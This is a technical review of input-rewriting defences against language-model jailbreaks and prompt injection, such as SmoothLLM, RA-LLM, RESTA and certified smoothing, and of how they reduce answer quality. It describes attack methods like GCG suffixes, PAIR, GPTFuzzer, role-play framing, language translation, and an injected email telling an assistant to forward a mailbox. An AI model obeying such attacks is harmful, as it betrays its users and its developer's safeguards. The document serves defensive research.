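# Input-rewriting defences and distribution shift in language models

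## Input rewriting and the training distribution

An input-rewriting defence changes a prompt before a language model reads it, in order to stop attacks. The attacks are either prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, or instructions that a third party has planted in a web page or an email for the model to find. Some of these defences add small errors throughout the prompt. Others blank out words and fill them in again, or use a second language model to paraphrase the whole prompt. All of them rely on the assumption that an attack depends on its exact wording and an ordinary request does not.

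Input-rewriting defences also rewrite harmless prompts, which make up nearly all of the model's input in most deployments. Rewriting can remove a detail from a harmless prompt or make the prompt unlike the text the model was trained on. A developer considering such a defence has to weigh that damage against any protection it provides.

### The pipeline

An input-rewriting defence passes a user's prompt $x$ through a rewriter $T$ before it reaches the target model $f$, so the user gets $f(T(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. The rewriter may be a fixed rule, a random process or another model. The defence leaves $f$ unchanged and does not require access to its weights, so it also suits people who can reach a model only through a company's interface.

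Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, built a recent example. Their rewriter inserts punctuation at chosen points in the prompt. To find the points and the characters, they generated candidate rules at random, kept those that most reduced the harmfulness of a model's replies to jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training), and recombined the survivors over 105 generations. Applied to a harmless request, a rule of this sort does something like the following:

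> Before: Name three vegetables that grow in shade, in alphabetical order.
>
> After: Name three !!!vegetables that grow [in" shade, in alphabetical/;~ order.

The rewriting keeps every word, and people can read the second line without much trouble, as can most models. Across 33 open-weight models, the mean grade for answers to 1,120 short questions from Quora fell from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10, while the mean harmfulness of replies to malicious prompts fell from 6.65 to 4.48. The search for a rule never rewarded good answers to harmless prompts; it only capped the amount of inserted text. Reš and colleagues warn against assuming that the loss would be as small for coding, long answers or multi-turn conversations, none of which they tested.

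Three related kinds of defence leave the user's words unchanged. The first is a filter, which Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), describe as a function that returns either "allow" or "block". A blocked prompt gets a stock refusal, and an allowed one reaches the model unchanged. The second is safety text, an instruction that the developer puts before or after the prompt, such as a reminder to put safety ahead of helpfulness. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, class it separately from changes to the prompt itself, although it does change the model's input as a whole. The third is output rewriting. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a system that rewrites each reply, so the target model answers the prompt as the user typed it. Answer quality still fell on MT-Bench, where a language model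 grades conversational answers, with a score of 8.34 against 8.99 for the unmodified model.

The categories overlap a little. Several defences send many altered copies of a prompt to the model and then compare the replies, so they both rewrite inputs and filter outputs. Wang and colleagues classify them as defences that act on outputs.

Filters and safety text mostly hurt ordinary users by causing refusals, whereas a rewriter can hurt them even when the model still answers every question. On the same Quora questions, Reš and colleagues also tried a piece of safety text called Goal Prioritization, and the mean grade fell to 5.70 because the models became cautious about harmless questions. With the filter Llama Guard, the mean grade fell to 1.10, though they acknowledge that the way they set up the filter may well explain such a low figure.

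### What the defences face

Before a model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token-level attack adds a machine-optimised string of tokens, usually gibberish, to a harmful request. The standard example is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses the model's gradients to pick replacement tokens that make a compliant answer more likely. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested defences against GCG in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, using a 20-token suffix optimised over 500 steps. The suffix raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Vicuna-7B, a small chat model of that year, from 5% to 79%. Rewriting first became attractive as a defence because such a suffix tends to stop working after small edits.

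Fluent attacks are written in ordinary language and work through their meaning. The attacker may give the model a character to play, wrap the request in a story, or approach the forbidden subject gradually over several turns. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review since extended to cover work up to 2026, describes many of these attacks. People write some of them, and programs generate others. PAIR uses one language model to revise attacks against another, often succeeding within 20 queries, and AutoDAN uses a genetic search to produce attacks that still read as normal prose. This matters for rewriting defences because a rewriter that faithfully preserves the meaning of a prompt will also preserve the meaning of a fluent attack.

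Newer models can still be jailbroken. Hong and colleagues ran sixteen attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, but GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates human-written jailbreak templates, succeeded 41.8% of the time.

Prompt injection, in the strict sense, means instructions hidden in data the model has to process, such as a line in an email telling an assistant to forward the whole mailbox. The user is the victim, not the attacker. (Peng and colleagues use the term more loosely, for malicious instructions embedded in any harmless-looking prompt.) A rewriter meant for this threat has to work on the retrieved text but can leave the user's request unchanged.

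### Measures of protection and cost

Gibberish is easy to spot because a language model finds it improbable. Perplexity puts a number on that. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$\mathrm{ppl}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on (geometric) average, as surprised as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Jain and colleagues set a limit at the highest perplexity found among a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, and it caught practically every GCG prompt. It also caught about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when they checked the text in short windows. People write odd things for innocent reasons, and a high perplexity is weak evidence of an attack when it comes alone.

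The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful or unauthorised behaviour. A person or a program has to decide which replies count. Hong and colleagues ran the same automated judge twice on one set of saved replies. The judge labelled 83–94% of the replies harmful when given the disguised attack prompt alongside each reply, and 3–18% when given the original harmful request instead.

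ASR can also be low because the model doesn't understand the request. In the same study, Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, complied with 55.2% of harmful requests when they were undisguised, but with only 24.8% on average when attacks rewrote them as code, reversed text, ASCII art and other forms. The model often failed to understand the disguised requests. If a defender's rewriting confuses the model in the same way, ASR will fall, but the model will also misunderstand harmless requests.

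Benign utility is how well the defended system serves harmless prompts. Researchers measure it by accuracy on questions with known answers, by how often a judge prefers the answers to those of a reference model (the win rate), or by completed tasks. The benign answering rate is a cruder measure, the share of harmless prompts that get an answer and not a refusal. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023) reported it alongside ASR for a defence that tests randomly shortened copies of each prompt, and found it close to 100% with as few as ten copies. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, used the same measure on 230 trivia questions. Their defence, which masks the less informative parts of a prompt, lowered the rate from 97.8% to 96.5% on one model. It therefore caused few extra refusals on that model, but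 the measure does not show whether the answers were still right. Wang and colleagues measure utility by the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that a defence wrongly flags or blocks, which has the same limitation.

Input rewriting can make a model's answers much less accurate while barely increasing refusals. Hong and colleagues tested a defence that reconstructs the prompt from the model's own first reply. On IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, such as those about format, accuracy fell by 60.0 percentage points on six models accessed through an API and by 39.2 points on five open-weight models. Refusals on open-ended tasks rose by only 2.6 and 4.2 points, respectively. On multiple-choice questions, the six API models lost 78.5 points from an initial accuracy of 89.2%, while refusals rose by 5.3 points. This is probably because a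 reply consisting of the letter "B" contains almost no information from which to reconstruct a question. The samples were small (100 IFEval prompts and 50 questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks), but sampling error does not explain differences this large.

The effect on accuracy depends on the kind of task. In the same experiments, SmoothLLM, which makes random character edits, barely changed the open-weight models' multiple-choice accuracy (up 1.4 points) but lowered their scores on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, by 13.9 points. A model needs less information from a prompt to pick one of several listed options than to follow every instruction in it.

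### What the model was trained on

One suspect for these losses is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. Suppose that harmless prompts follow a distribution $P$, so that $P(x)$ is the probability of the prompt $x$. Rewriting replaces $P$ with the distribution of $T(x)$:

$$P_T(x')=\sum_{x}P(x)\,\Pr[T(x)=x'].$$

The target model now receives inputs from $P_T$ instead of $P$. The effect of this change depends on how far $P_T$ is from the text on which the model learned to answer, compared with how far $P$ was. Rewriting need not increase that distance, and a paraphraser that tidies a hurried, misspelled question may bring it closer to the training data.

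Language models are trained in stages that use different data. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, uses a huge collection that includes typing errors, broken words and partly garbled pages. Later training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests uses a far smaller and narrower set of examples. A prompt with letters out of place may therefore resemble pretraining text but not the examples used to train refusals. The model can then interpret the request correctly and still fail to recognise it as one it should refuse. Attackers already exploit one such gap by translating harmful requests into languages that pretraining covered but safety training mostly did not, a method that Peng and colleagues describe.

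Jain and colleagues proposed this explanation after splitting prompts into unusual tokens. The models still answered coherently, which the researchers attributed to the misspelled and chopped-up words in pretraining data, but they seemed to refuse harmful requests less reliably. Harmful requests with no attack attached succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, up from 6%. The evidence is thin, because the rate rose only from 31% to 33% on Guanaco and fell from 78% to 73% on Falcon.

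Hong and colleagues have since found something similar with random character edits. SmoothLLM turned a safe reply into a harmful one for 11.3% of harmful requests that carried no attack on the open-weight models, and for 2.3% on the models behind interfaces. A gap in safety training would produce that result, but undefended models often complied with half of the requests sampled, and almost any disturbance might change some replies to borderline requests from safe to harmful. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's safety-training data, so they must infer the gap from behaviour like this.

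Rewriting a harmless prompt can remove information as well as make its form unfamiliar. In the vegetable example, the version with stray punctuation looks odd but keeps all the information in the request. A summariser might turn the same request into "Which vegetables grow in shade?", a sentence as ordinary as any in the training data, but this drops the number and the alphabetical order, and no model could recover them from the summary.

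The rewriter might also change the request into something else. Jain and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT, their paraphraser, occasionally answered a prompt instead of rewording it. The target model, Vicuna, then received something like "Chard, lettuce and spinach grow in shade" and thanked the user for the information.

Only the punctuation case involves unfamiliar form alone; real rewriters mix the three causes. The masking defence of Liu and colleagues replaces the tokens it classifies as uninformative with full stops, which both removes information and leaves unfamiliar text. They warn that the full stops may be "out-of-distribution" for target models other than the one they trained the defence with. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to vary the form of the input while holding its information fixed.

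Researchers can look for a shift in the input, in the model's probabilities, or in the model's behaviour. To check the input, they compare the perplexity of $T(x)$ with that of $x$. This takes little compute and detects unusual text, but it would miss the summary about vegetables, which reads as normal text. The result also depends on which model does the scoring, since different models assign different probabilities to the same text.

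For the probabilities, they give the model a fixed answer $y$ one token at a time, once after the original prompt and once after the rewritten one, and compare its predictions for each next token. Liu and colleagues add up the differences as

$$\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[f(\cdot\mid T(x),y_{<t})\,\big\|\,f(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. They use the sum as a penalty in training, to keep the masked prompt from straying too far, but it would serve equally well as a gauge. It registers lost information and a changed request along with unfamiliar form, and cannot say which of them moved the predictions.

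Of the three, behaviour is the one users notice, through wrong answers, ignored instructions and needless refusals. It is also the hardest to trace to a cause. When Liu and colleagues masked too much of a prompt, the target model could fail to make sense of the rest and begin its reply with "I'm sorry, but it's unclear". Someone counting refusals could easily mistake that reply for caution.

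## Random edits to characters and tokens, combined by voting

SmoothLLM relies on the fact that GCG suffixes break easily. It makes several copies of a prompt, puts random errors into each, runs the model on all of them and takes a vote on the replies. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as the first algorithm designed to stop jailbreaks, and a journal version followed in 2025. The models it defended, mostly Llama 2 and Vicuna, are long out of date, so the reported numbers are only of historical interest, but researchers still test the design on newer models.

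To check the premise, Robey and colleagues took GCG attacks and edited only the suffix, not the harmful request. At almost every edit rate from 5% to 20% of the suffix's characters, the attack success rate fell by at least half, and at 10% it fell below 1% for some kinds of edit. A real defender doesn't know whether a prompt has a suffix or where it is. SmoothLLM therefore edits the entire prompt, and if the prompt is harmless, every edit damages the user's own words.

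### Three kinds of random error

The edit rate $q$ is the percentage of characters that SmoothLLM edits, and the new characters come at random from an alphabet of 100 letters, digits, punctuation marks and white-space characters. An insert edit picks $q$% of the characters in the prompt and adds a random character after each. A swap edit replaces $q$% of the characters with random ones. A patch edit also replaces $q$% of them, but in a single unbroken run. At 10%, the 64-character request about vegetables gets six new characters:

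> Insert: Na@me three vegetVables that grow in5 shade, i]n alph=abetical orde%r.
>
> Swap: Nam% three vegetaQles that gr0w in shade, iZ alphabe=ical ordeX.
>
> Patch: Name three ve7]Kq&Pes that grow in shade, in alphabetical order.

Longer prompts take proportionally more damage. With swaps at 10%, a 200-character prompt has 20 characters hit. A particular five-letter word escapes all of them with probability

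$$\frac{\binom{195}{20}}{\binom{200}{20}}\approx 0.9^5\approx 0.59,$$

so about two in five such words come out misspelled. A ten-letter word escapes with probability 0.34. Long words tend to carry the subject of a request, which is unfortunate, although a model can often guess them from context.

Numbers are harder to recover. Ten of the 100 characters are digits, so a swap that hits a digit has a 9% chance of turning it into a different digit. "Under 30 minutes" might become "under 80 minutes", which leaves the model with a prompt that looks normal but contains the wrong information.

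A patch corrupts a few neighbouring words and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so a five-letter word in the middle of the same 200-character prompt has a 0.87 probability of being left intact. Whether that is better for the user depends on which words the patch covers. In the example above, it removed the only word that tells the model what to list.

### What the vote decides

SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt, $Q_1,\dots,Q_N$, with fresh random edits in each, and gets the target model's reply to every copy. A judge, which may be a simple program or another model, marks each reply 1 if it looks like a successful jailbreak and 0 if it does not. If more than half of the replies get a 1, the verdict $V$ is 1. Otherwise, including when there is a tie, it is 0. The defence then picks at random one of the replies whose mark agrees with the verdict, and returns it to the user. With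 $f$ for the target model and $J$ for the judge,

$$V=\mathbb{1}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}J(f(Q_j))>\frac12\Big],\qquad \text{output}=f(Q)\ \text{for some copy } Q \text{ with } J(f(Q))=V.$$

Voting can determine whether the user gets a refusal, but the answer itself is the model's reply to one damaged copy of the prompt. Using more copies makes the vote more stable but doesn't improve the answer, which still depends on one set of random errors. For example, a user who asks for an essay of 300 words may get a reply to a prompt that says "3g0 words".

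When the verdict is 1, SmoothLLM returns a reply that its own judge has marked as a jailbreak. A judge good enough to run the vote could instead be used as an output filter to withhold such replies.

How the defence handles a harmless prompt depends a good deal on the judge. For the GCG experiments, Robey and colleagues used a program that searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and marked any reply without them as a jailbreak. This program would mark a soup recipe as a jailbreak. That does ordinary users no harm, because most copies of a soup question get an answer, so the replies marked as jailbreaks win the vote and the user receives one of them.

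For a different attack, PAIR, the judge was Llama Guard, a model that looks for harmful content. Such a judge should give a 0 to every reply to a harmless prompt, including needless refusals and claims that the question makes no sense. The defence then cannot favour a good answer over a bad one. If the edits confuse the defended model on three copies out of ten, the user has a 30% chance of getting a confused reply.

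### When a majority defeats an attack

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a single edited copy of an attack fails to jailbreak the model. SmoothLLM draws the edits for each copy independently, so the number $s$ of copies that defeat the attack follows a binomial distribution, and the whole defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{N/2\,\le\, s\,\le\, N}\frac{N!}{s!\,(N-s)!}\,\alpha^{s}(1-\alpha)^{N-s}.$$

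If $\alpha=0.8$, the probability that a majority of five copies succeeds is $0.205+0.410+0.328\approx0.94$, where the terms are the probabilities of three, four and five successes. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common, so if $\alpha=0.4$, the probability of success falls from 0.4 with one copy to 0.32 with five.

To calculate $\alpha$ itself, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is *k-unstable*: the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. Under this assumption, edits to the harmful request make no difference, and every changed character in the suffix counts the same. For swaps, with $m$ characters in the prompt, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, $M$ characters swapped and an alphabet of $v$ characters, this gives

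$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}\sum_{\ell=k}^{i}\binom{i}{\ell}\Big(\frac{v-1}{v}\Big)^{\ell}\Big(\frac{1}{v}\Big)^{i-\ell}.$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly $i$ of the swaps land in the suffix. The inner sum is the probability that at least $k$ of those swaps bring in a new character, since a random draw sometimes repeats the old one. (The 2024 revision of *SMOOTHLLM* prints $\binom{M}{i}$ where $\binom{m_S}{i}$ stands here. That must be a slip, because the printed fraction can exceed 1. It equals 2 for a two-character prompt with a one-character suffix when both characters are swapped.)

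The average attack on Llama 2 in their experiments had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. An edit rate of 5% swaps eight characters, on average four or five of them in the suffix. One copy then defeats the suffix with probability 0.99 if $k=2$, 0.51 if $k=5$ and 0.01 if $k=8$. Using ten copies raises the probability for $k=5$ to 0.66 but does not help when $k=8$. At an edit rate of 10%, one copy defeats even the $k=8$ suffix with probability 0.79, and ten copies do so with probability 0.99.

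The calculation shows how steeply the protection depends on matching the edit rate to the attack. It isn't a guarantee in the usual sense, because a defender can't know $k$ for an unseen attack. It also doesn't cover fluent attacks, which may have no fragile suffix.

### Attack success and answer quality by edit rate

With no defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. An edit rate of 5% halved both figures. With swaps and more than six copies, both success rates fell below 1%. Even two copies helped a lot, because a tie counts as safe, so the attack has to succeed on both. At a 10% edit rate, two copies with swaps cut the success rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. Patches did worse, at 39.8% and 11.0%, probably in part because a patch can land entirely in the request and leave the suffix unchanged.

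With four copies or fewer, an edit rate of 20% sometimes gave a higher measured ASR than a lower edit rate. Robey and colleagues read the replies and found that the model had sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Those replies contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so the judge counted them as jailbreaks, which inflated the ASR. The replies also show that at 20% the model could no longer understand some requests, and a harmless request edited that heavily would be no easier to read.

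To measure how much the edits reduce performance on benign prompts, Robey and colleagues ran multiple-choice and classification benchmarks at edit rates of 2% and 5%. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 20 copies on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning, two options per question) and OpenBookQA (elementary science, four options).

| Model and edit rate | PIQA, swap | PIQA, patch | OpenBookQA, swap | OpenBookQA, patch |
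|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unedited | 76.7 | 76.7 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama 2, 2% | 69.2 | 72.6 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama 2, 5% | 64.3 | 70.3 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| Vicuna, unedited | 77.4 | 77.4 | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| Vicuna, 2% | 70.7 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| Vicuna, 5% | 66.1 | 71.9 | 23.2 | 25.8 |

Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores as particularly close on OpenBookQA and on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful statements. These small gaps are weak evidence that the edits do little harm, because the undefended models scored little above chance on both tests. Guessing gets 25% on OpenBookQA, and at an edit rate of 5% both models fall to about that level. On ToxiGen, a yes-or-no task, the undefended models scored 51.6% and 52.9%, so they had almost nothing to lose. PIQA is more informative because the undefended models scored well above chance. Swaps at 5% lowered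 Llama 2's score there by 12.4 points, nearly half of its margin over guessing.

PIQA accuracy also rose with the number of copies. For Llama 2 with 5% swaps, it rose from 55.1% with two copies to 64.3% with 20. Extra copies shouldn't have this effect in the defence as defined above, which returns one reply and never compares the answers' content. Robey and colleagues attribute the rise to a better estimate of the majority vote, so they presumably took the option chosen in most replies. That works for a question with two options but not for an essay or code, where no two replies are the same. The 20-copy figures therefore probably understate the loss on open-ended requests.

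Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, measured that loss by running SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B with ten copies of each prompt and 10% of characters swapped. GCG's ASR dropped from 94% to 7%, but the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, dropped from 61.5% to 27.8%, and accuracy on IFEval dropped from 47% to 24%. Robey and colleagues had also found that IFEval scores fell roughly linearly as the edit rate rose, and they considered the trade-off manageable only up to a rate of about 5%.

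More recent models seem less affected. Hong and colleagues measured a smaller drop in IFEval scores with newer open-weight models, though on a different sample of prompts.

It isn't clear that damaging prompts with random edits protects against GCG any better than a perplexity filter, which leaves every accepted prompt unchanged. In Robey and colleagues' own comparison, the filter reduced GCG's average ASR across four models to 0.5%, against 0.75% for SmoothLLM with ten copies and an edit rate of 5%. Hase and colleagues found that such a filter could catch every GCG prompt in their set while rejecting under 1% of the harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and IFEval, though Jain and colleagues' filter rejected rather more. The filter also needs no extra replies from the target model, while SmoothLLM needs $N$. Running the copies in parallel kept the delay small. With Vicuna, SmoothLLM took 4.2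 seconds per prompt with ten copies and 3.7 with two.

The argument for random edits has to rest on attacks that a perplexity filter misses.

### Answering the original prompt

A defence can use the edited copies only to detect an attack, and then have the model answer the original prompt. Robey and colleagues tried a version of this with a voting threshold so high that a safe reply to even one of the $N$ copies makes the verdict 0, in which case the defence returns the reply to the original prompt. On IFEval, its scores matched those of the undefended model at every edit rate, as one would expect.

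They also report nearly the same protection as before, with an ASR of 0% for GCG on Vicuna, compared with 58% undefended. This is hard to reconcile with the rule as they state it. If an attack works on the original prompt but the edits break it in most copies, the verdict is 0 and the rule returns the reply to the original prompt, which is the jailbreak. The code presumably did something else, such as refusing when the copies drew refusals, but they don't specify what.

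RA-LLM, the defence from *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, uses a rule that avoids this problem. It makes copies of the prompt with randomly chosen tokens dropped, and counts how many the model refuses. If the share of refusals exceeds a set threshold, the user gets a refusal; otherwise, the model answers the full original prompt. Dropping tokens usually damages a machine-optimised suffix. If each token is dropped with probability 0.3, a 20-token suffix stays intact in fewer than one in a thousand copies.

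Random dropping could also damage a harmless request, for instance by deleting the word "not", but in RA-LLM the damage affects only the check. A prompt that passes gets the answer it would have got with no defence, so ordinary users are affected only by wrong refusals and the time and money spent on the extra copies. This makes RA-LLM's reported benign answering rate of close to 100% more informative than the same rate for SmoothLLM, which could include many poor answers.

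RESTA, a defence by Hase and colleagues, uses noisy copies of the prompt only to write the beginning of the answer. The beginning matters because a reply that opens with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to comply, and one that opens with "Sorry, but I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, a tendency that GCG also exploits. The model predicts the next token for each of ten noisy copies, and RESTA adds the most common prediction to all ten. After 20 tokens, the model finishes the answer from the clean prompt and the opening that the vote produced.

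In RESTA proper, the noise goes into the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its input tokens, and not into the text. That requires access to the model's internals, which SmoothLLM does not. For comparison, Hase and colleagues also ran a version with random character edits. These are the results for GCG on Vicuna-13B, in per cent:

| Defence | ASR | AlpacaEval win rate | IFEval accuracy |
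|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 61.5 | 47 |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swaps | 7 | 27.8 | 24 |
| Character edits (8% patches), first 20 tokens | 44 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Embedding noise, lower setting, first 20 tokens | 9 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Embedding noise, higher setting, first 20 tokens | 2 | 50.3 | 27.5 |

With character edits, switching back to the clean prompt after 20 tokens recovered more than half of the AlpacaEval loss, although some of that recovery may come from using patches instead of swaps. Switching back also let through far more attacks. Embedding noise did much better both on AlpacaEval and at stopping attacks.

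IFEval scores recovered less than AlpacaEval scores in every row. Perhaps the opening of a reply commits the model to a format, so if the first 20 tokens follow a misread instruction, the rest do too. A reply of 20 tokens or fewer doesn't benefit from the clean prompt, because it is generated entirely from the noisy copies.

The trade-off was far milder for another attack, a random search for suffixes, on Llama 2. Swapping 2% of the characters cut its ASR from 69% to 0%, while AlpacaEval fell from 51% to 50.5% and IFEval from 38.3% to 34.2%. How much a defender has to edit depends on how brittle the attack is, which the attacker can partly control.

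### Certificates for discrete text

The results so far all concern particular attacks. A certificate is a proof that no attack of a given size can change a decision, whatever method the attacker uses. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, was one of the earliest defences against jailbreaks to come with a certificate. It deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these. If the filter flags a harmful request in its plain form, an attacker cannot get that request through by appending a suffix within the limit, because one of the shortened versions is the plain request.

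The drawback is that a harmless prompt has to pass the filter many times as it is shortened. "How do I kill a process that has frozen?" is eventually cut to "How do I kill", which the filter may flag. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, raise another objection to certificates of this type. A few added words can make a harmful request harmless, for example by telling the model not to carry it out, but a detector guaranteed to ignore any suffix will still block it.

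Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, covers changes anywhere in the prompt. It uses a detector $f$ that gives a text a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). The smoothed score $g(x)$ is the average of $f$ over all possible random changes to the prompt $x$, and the smoothed detector flags $x$ if $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. The certified radius of a harmful prompt is the largest number of token changes for which the smoothed score provably stays at or above $\tau$.

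The simplest case is masking, where each token independently turns into a blank with probability $b$. Suppose that an attacker replaces $d$ tokens of $x$ and so produces $x'$. Mask the same positions in both prompts. With probability $b^d$ the blanks cover all $d$ of the replaced tokens, and the two masked texts are then identical and get the same score. In all other cases the scores differ by at most 1. Averaging over the masks gives

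$$g(x')\ \ge\ g(x)-(1-b^{d}).$$

If a harmful prompt has a smoothed score of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5, the score can fall by 0.45 without dropping below the threshold, so the proof requires $b^d\ge0.55$. Masking 90% of the tokens certifies five changes, since $0.9^5\approx0.59$ and $0.9^6\approx0.53$, but masking 30% certifies none, because $0.3$ is below 0.55.

So with an ordinary threshold, this guarantee requires masking most of the prompt. A 20-token request with 90% of its tokens masked has two visible tokens on average, too few for most detectors to still score it at 0.95.

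### Certificates as a knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues ask how strong such a proof can be, knowing only the detector's smoothed score on the original prompt. Among all detectors with that score, they look for the one whose score falls furthest when the attacker changes $d$ tokens. The score it falls to is the guaranteed minimum.

Finding this worst detector is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed capacity with items that each have a weight and a value. Here the items are all the texts $z$ that random changes could produce. The weight of a text is the probability of getting it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability of getting it from the attacked prompt. The detector has to flag texts whose weights add up to $g(x)$, and the worst detector does so with the lowest total value. To find it, one sorts the texts by the ratio of value to weight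 and flags them from the lowest ratio upwards until their weights add up to $g(x)$, taking a fraction of the last text if necessary.

For masking, which Chen and colleagues call the absorbing kernel, there are only two kinds of item. Texts that leave at least one changed position visible have a total weight of $1-b^d$ and a value of zero, because the attacked prompt can never produce them. Texts that mask all the changed positions have a total weight of $b^d$, and both prompts produce them equally often. The worst detector flags the zero-value texts first, then as much of the rest as it needs to reach a total weight of $g(x)$. Its score on the attacked prompt is $g(x)-(1-b^d)$, or zero if that is negative. This matches the earlier bound, so the simple argument already gives the best bound possible without knowing more about the detector.

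The uniform kernel replaces a token with a different one chosen at random from the vocabulary, instead of a blank. Any prompt can then produce any text, so no item has a value of exactly zero, and the guarantee for a given score is at least as strong as with masking, as long as the replacement rate isn't extreme. The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. Chen and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and found the same radius for both kernels at nearly every score they compared.

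If the bound is the same, getting a useful radius depends on the choice of threshold. Chen and colleagues set it at $4.6\times10^{-5}$, so the smoothed detector flags a prompt if at least about 46 in a million noisy copies look harmful. To get this number, they drew 100,000 noisy copies of each harmless prompt they took from MT-Bench. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the true rate at which it flags them is below $4.6\times10^{-5}$ with 99% confidence. To keep false alarms that rare, they instructed the detector to label anything unclear as safe. They chose and checked the threshold on the same prompts, so, as they point out, they have no independent estimate of how often harmless prompts would be flagged in general.

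With this threshold, a detector built from GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, using a million noisy copies of each prompt with one token in ten replaced at random. Masking tokens instead gave an average of 2.00. Detectors built from smaller models averaged between 1.00 and 1.92 across the two kinds of noise. In all cases, a diffusion language model tried to restore each noisy copy before it was passed to the detector.

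These radii depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it to 0.01 reduced the average radius for a set of three detectors from about 1.6 tokens to below one, and raising it to 0.1 reduced the average to zero. The low threshold also looks impractical for a live service. At a rate of 46 in a million, the defender would have to run about 22,000 copies of a prompt to expect one flagged copy, whereas SmoothLLM uses ten copies.

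For short requests, a radius of two tokens is close to the most that can be achieved. Chen and colleagues went through the same 50 requests and marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would take away the harmful meaning, which averaged about three tokens. Changing that many tokens can make a request harmless, and a good detector should then change its verdict. When they used GPT-4o to restore the masked copies for a Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius rose to 2.76, above their estimate of 2.12 for what the meaning of the requests allows. GPT-4o had sometimes filled in the harmful words from the context. A detector that does this is likely to cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts because they resemble harmful ones.

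The certificates cover only replaced tokens, not added or deleted ones, so they don't cover a plain GCG suffix. For suffixes, Chen and colleagues used a more restricted set-up that left the first ten tokens of the request unchanged, added 20 repetitions of a padding string at the end, and applied random replacement at a rate of 25% to everything after the first ten tokens. A Llama-3-8B detector then had an average certified radius of 6.41 replaced tokens within that region, which does not guarantee protection against every six-token suffix.

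The radius in this setting also grows with the replacement rate, to 11.47 at 50% and to infinity at 100%. At 100%, the detector receives ten intact tokens followed by noise, so nothing an attacker or a harmless user writes in the rest of the prompt can change its classification.

Chen and colleagues certify a detector's verdict, and the proof holds whether or not the verdict is right. If the smoothed detector wrongly flags a harmless prompt with a high score, small changes in wording won't get the prompt through. They also considered certifying the target model's replies directly, with a judge to decide which replies are safe, but the bound is too weak to be useful at any desirable threshold. With at most a quarter of the tokens masked and two or more changed, the highest score it can guarantee is 0.0625, even for a model that was perfectly safe before the changes. None of these proofs concerns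 the quality of an answer. If the target model receives the original prompt after the detector passes it, the answer is as good as it would have been with no defence. If the model receives a noisy copy instead, the certificate doesn't limit how much worse the answer can get.

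## Splitting the same text into unusual tokens

Retokenisation changes only where the tokeniser cuts the text. Every character stays in place, so a person reading the prompt would see no difference. Because the prompt keeps all its information, any drop in answer quality must come from its form. This makes retokenisation the cleanest case for studying distribution shift, unlike SmoothLLM, whose character edits damage the user's words.

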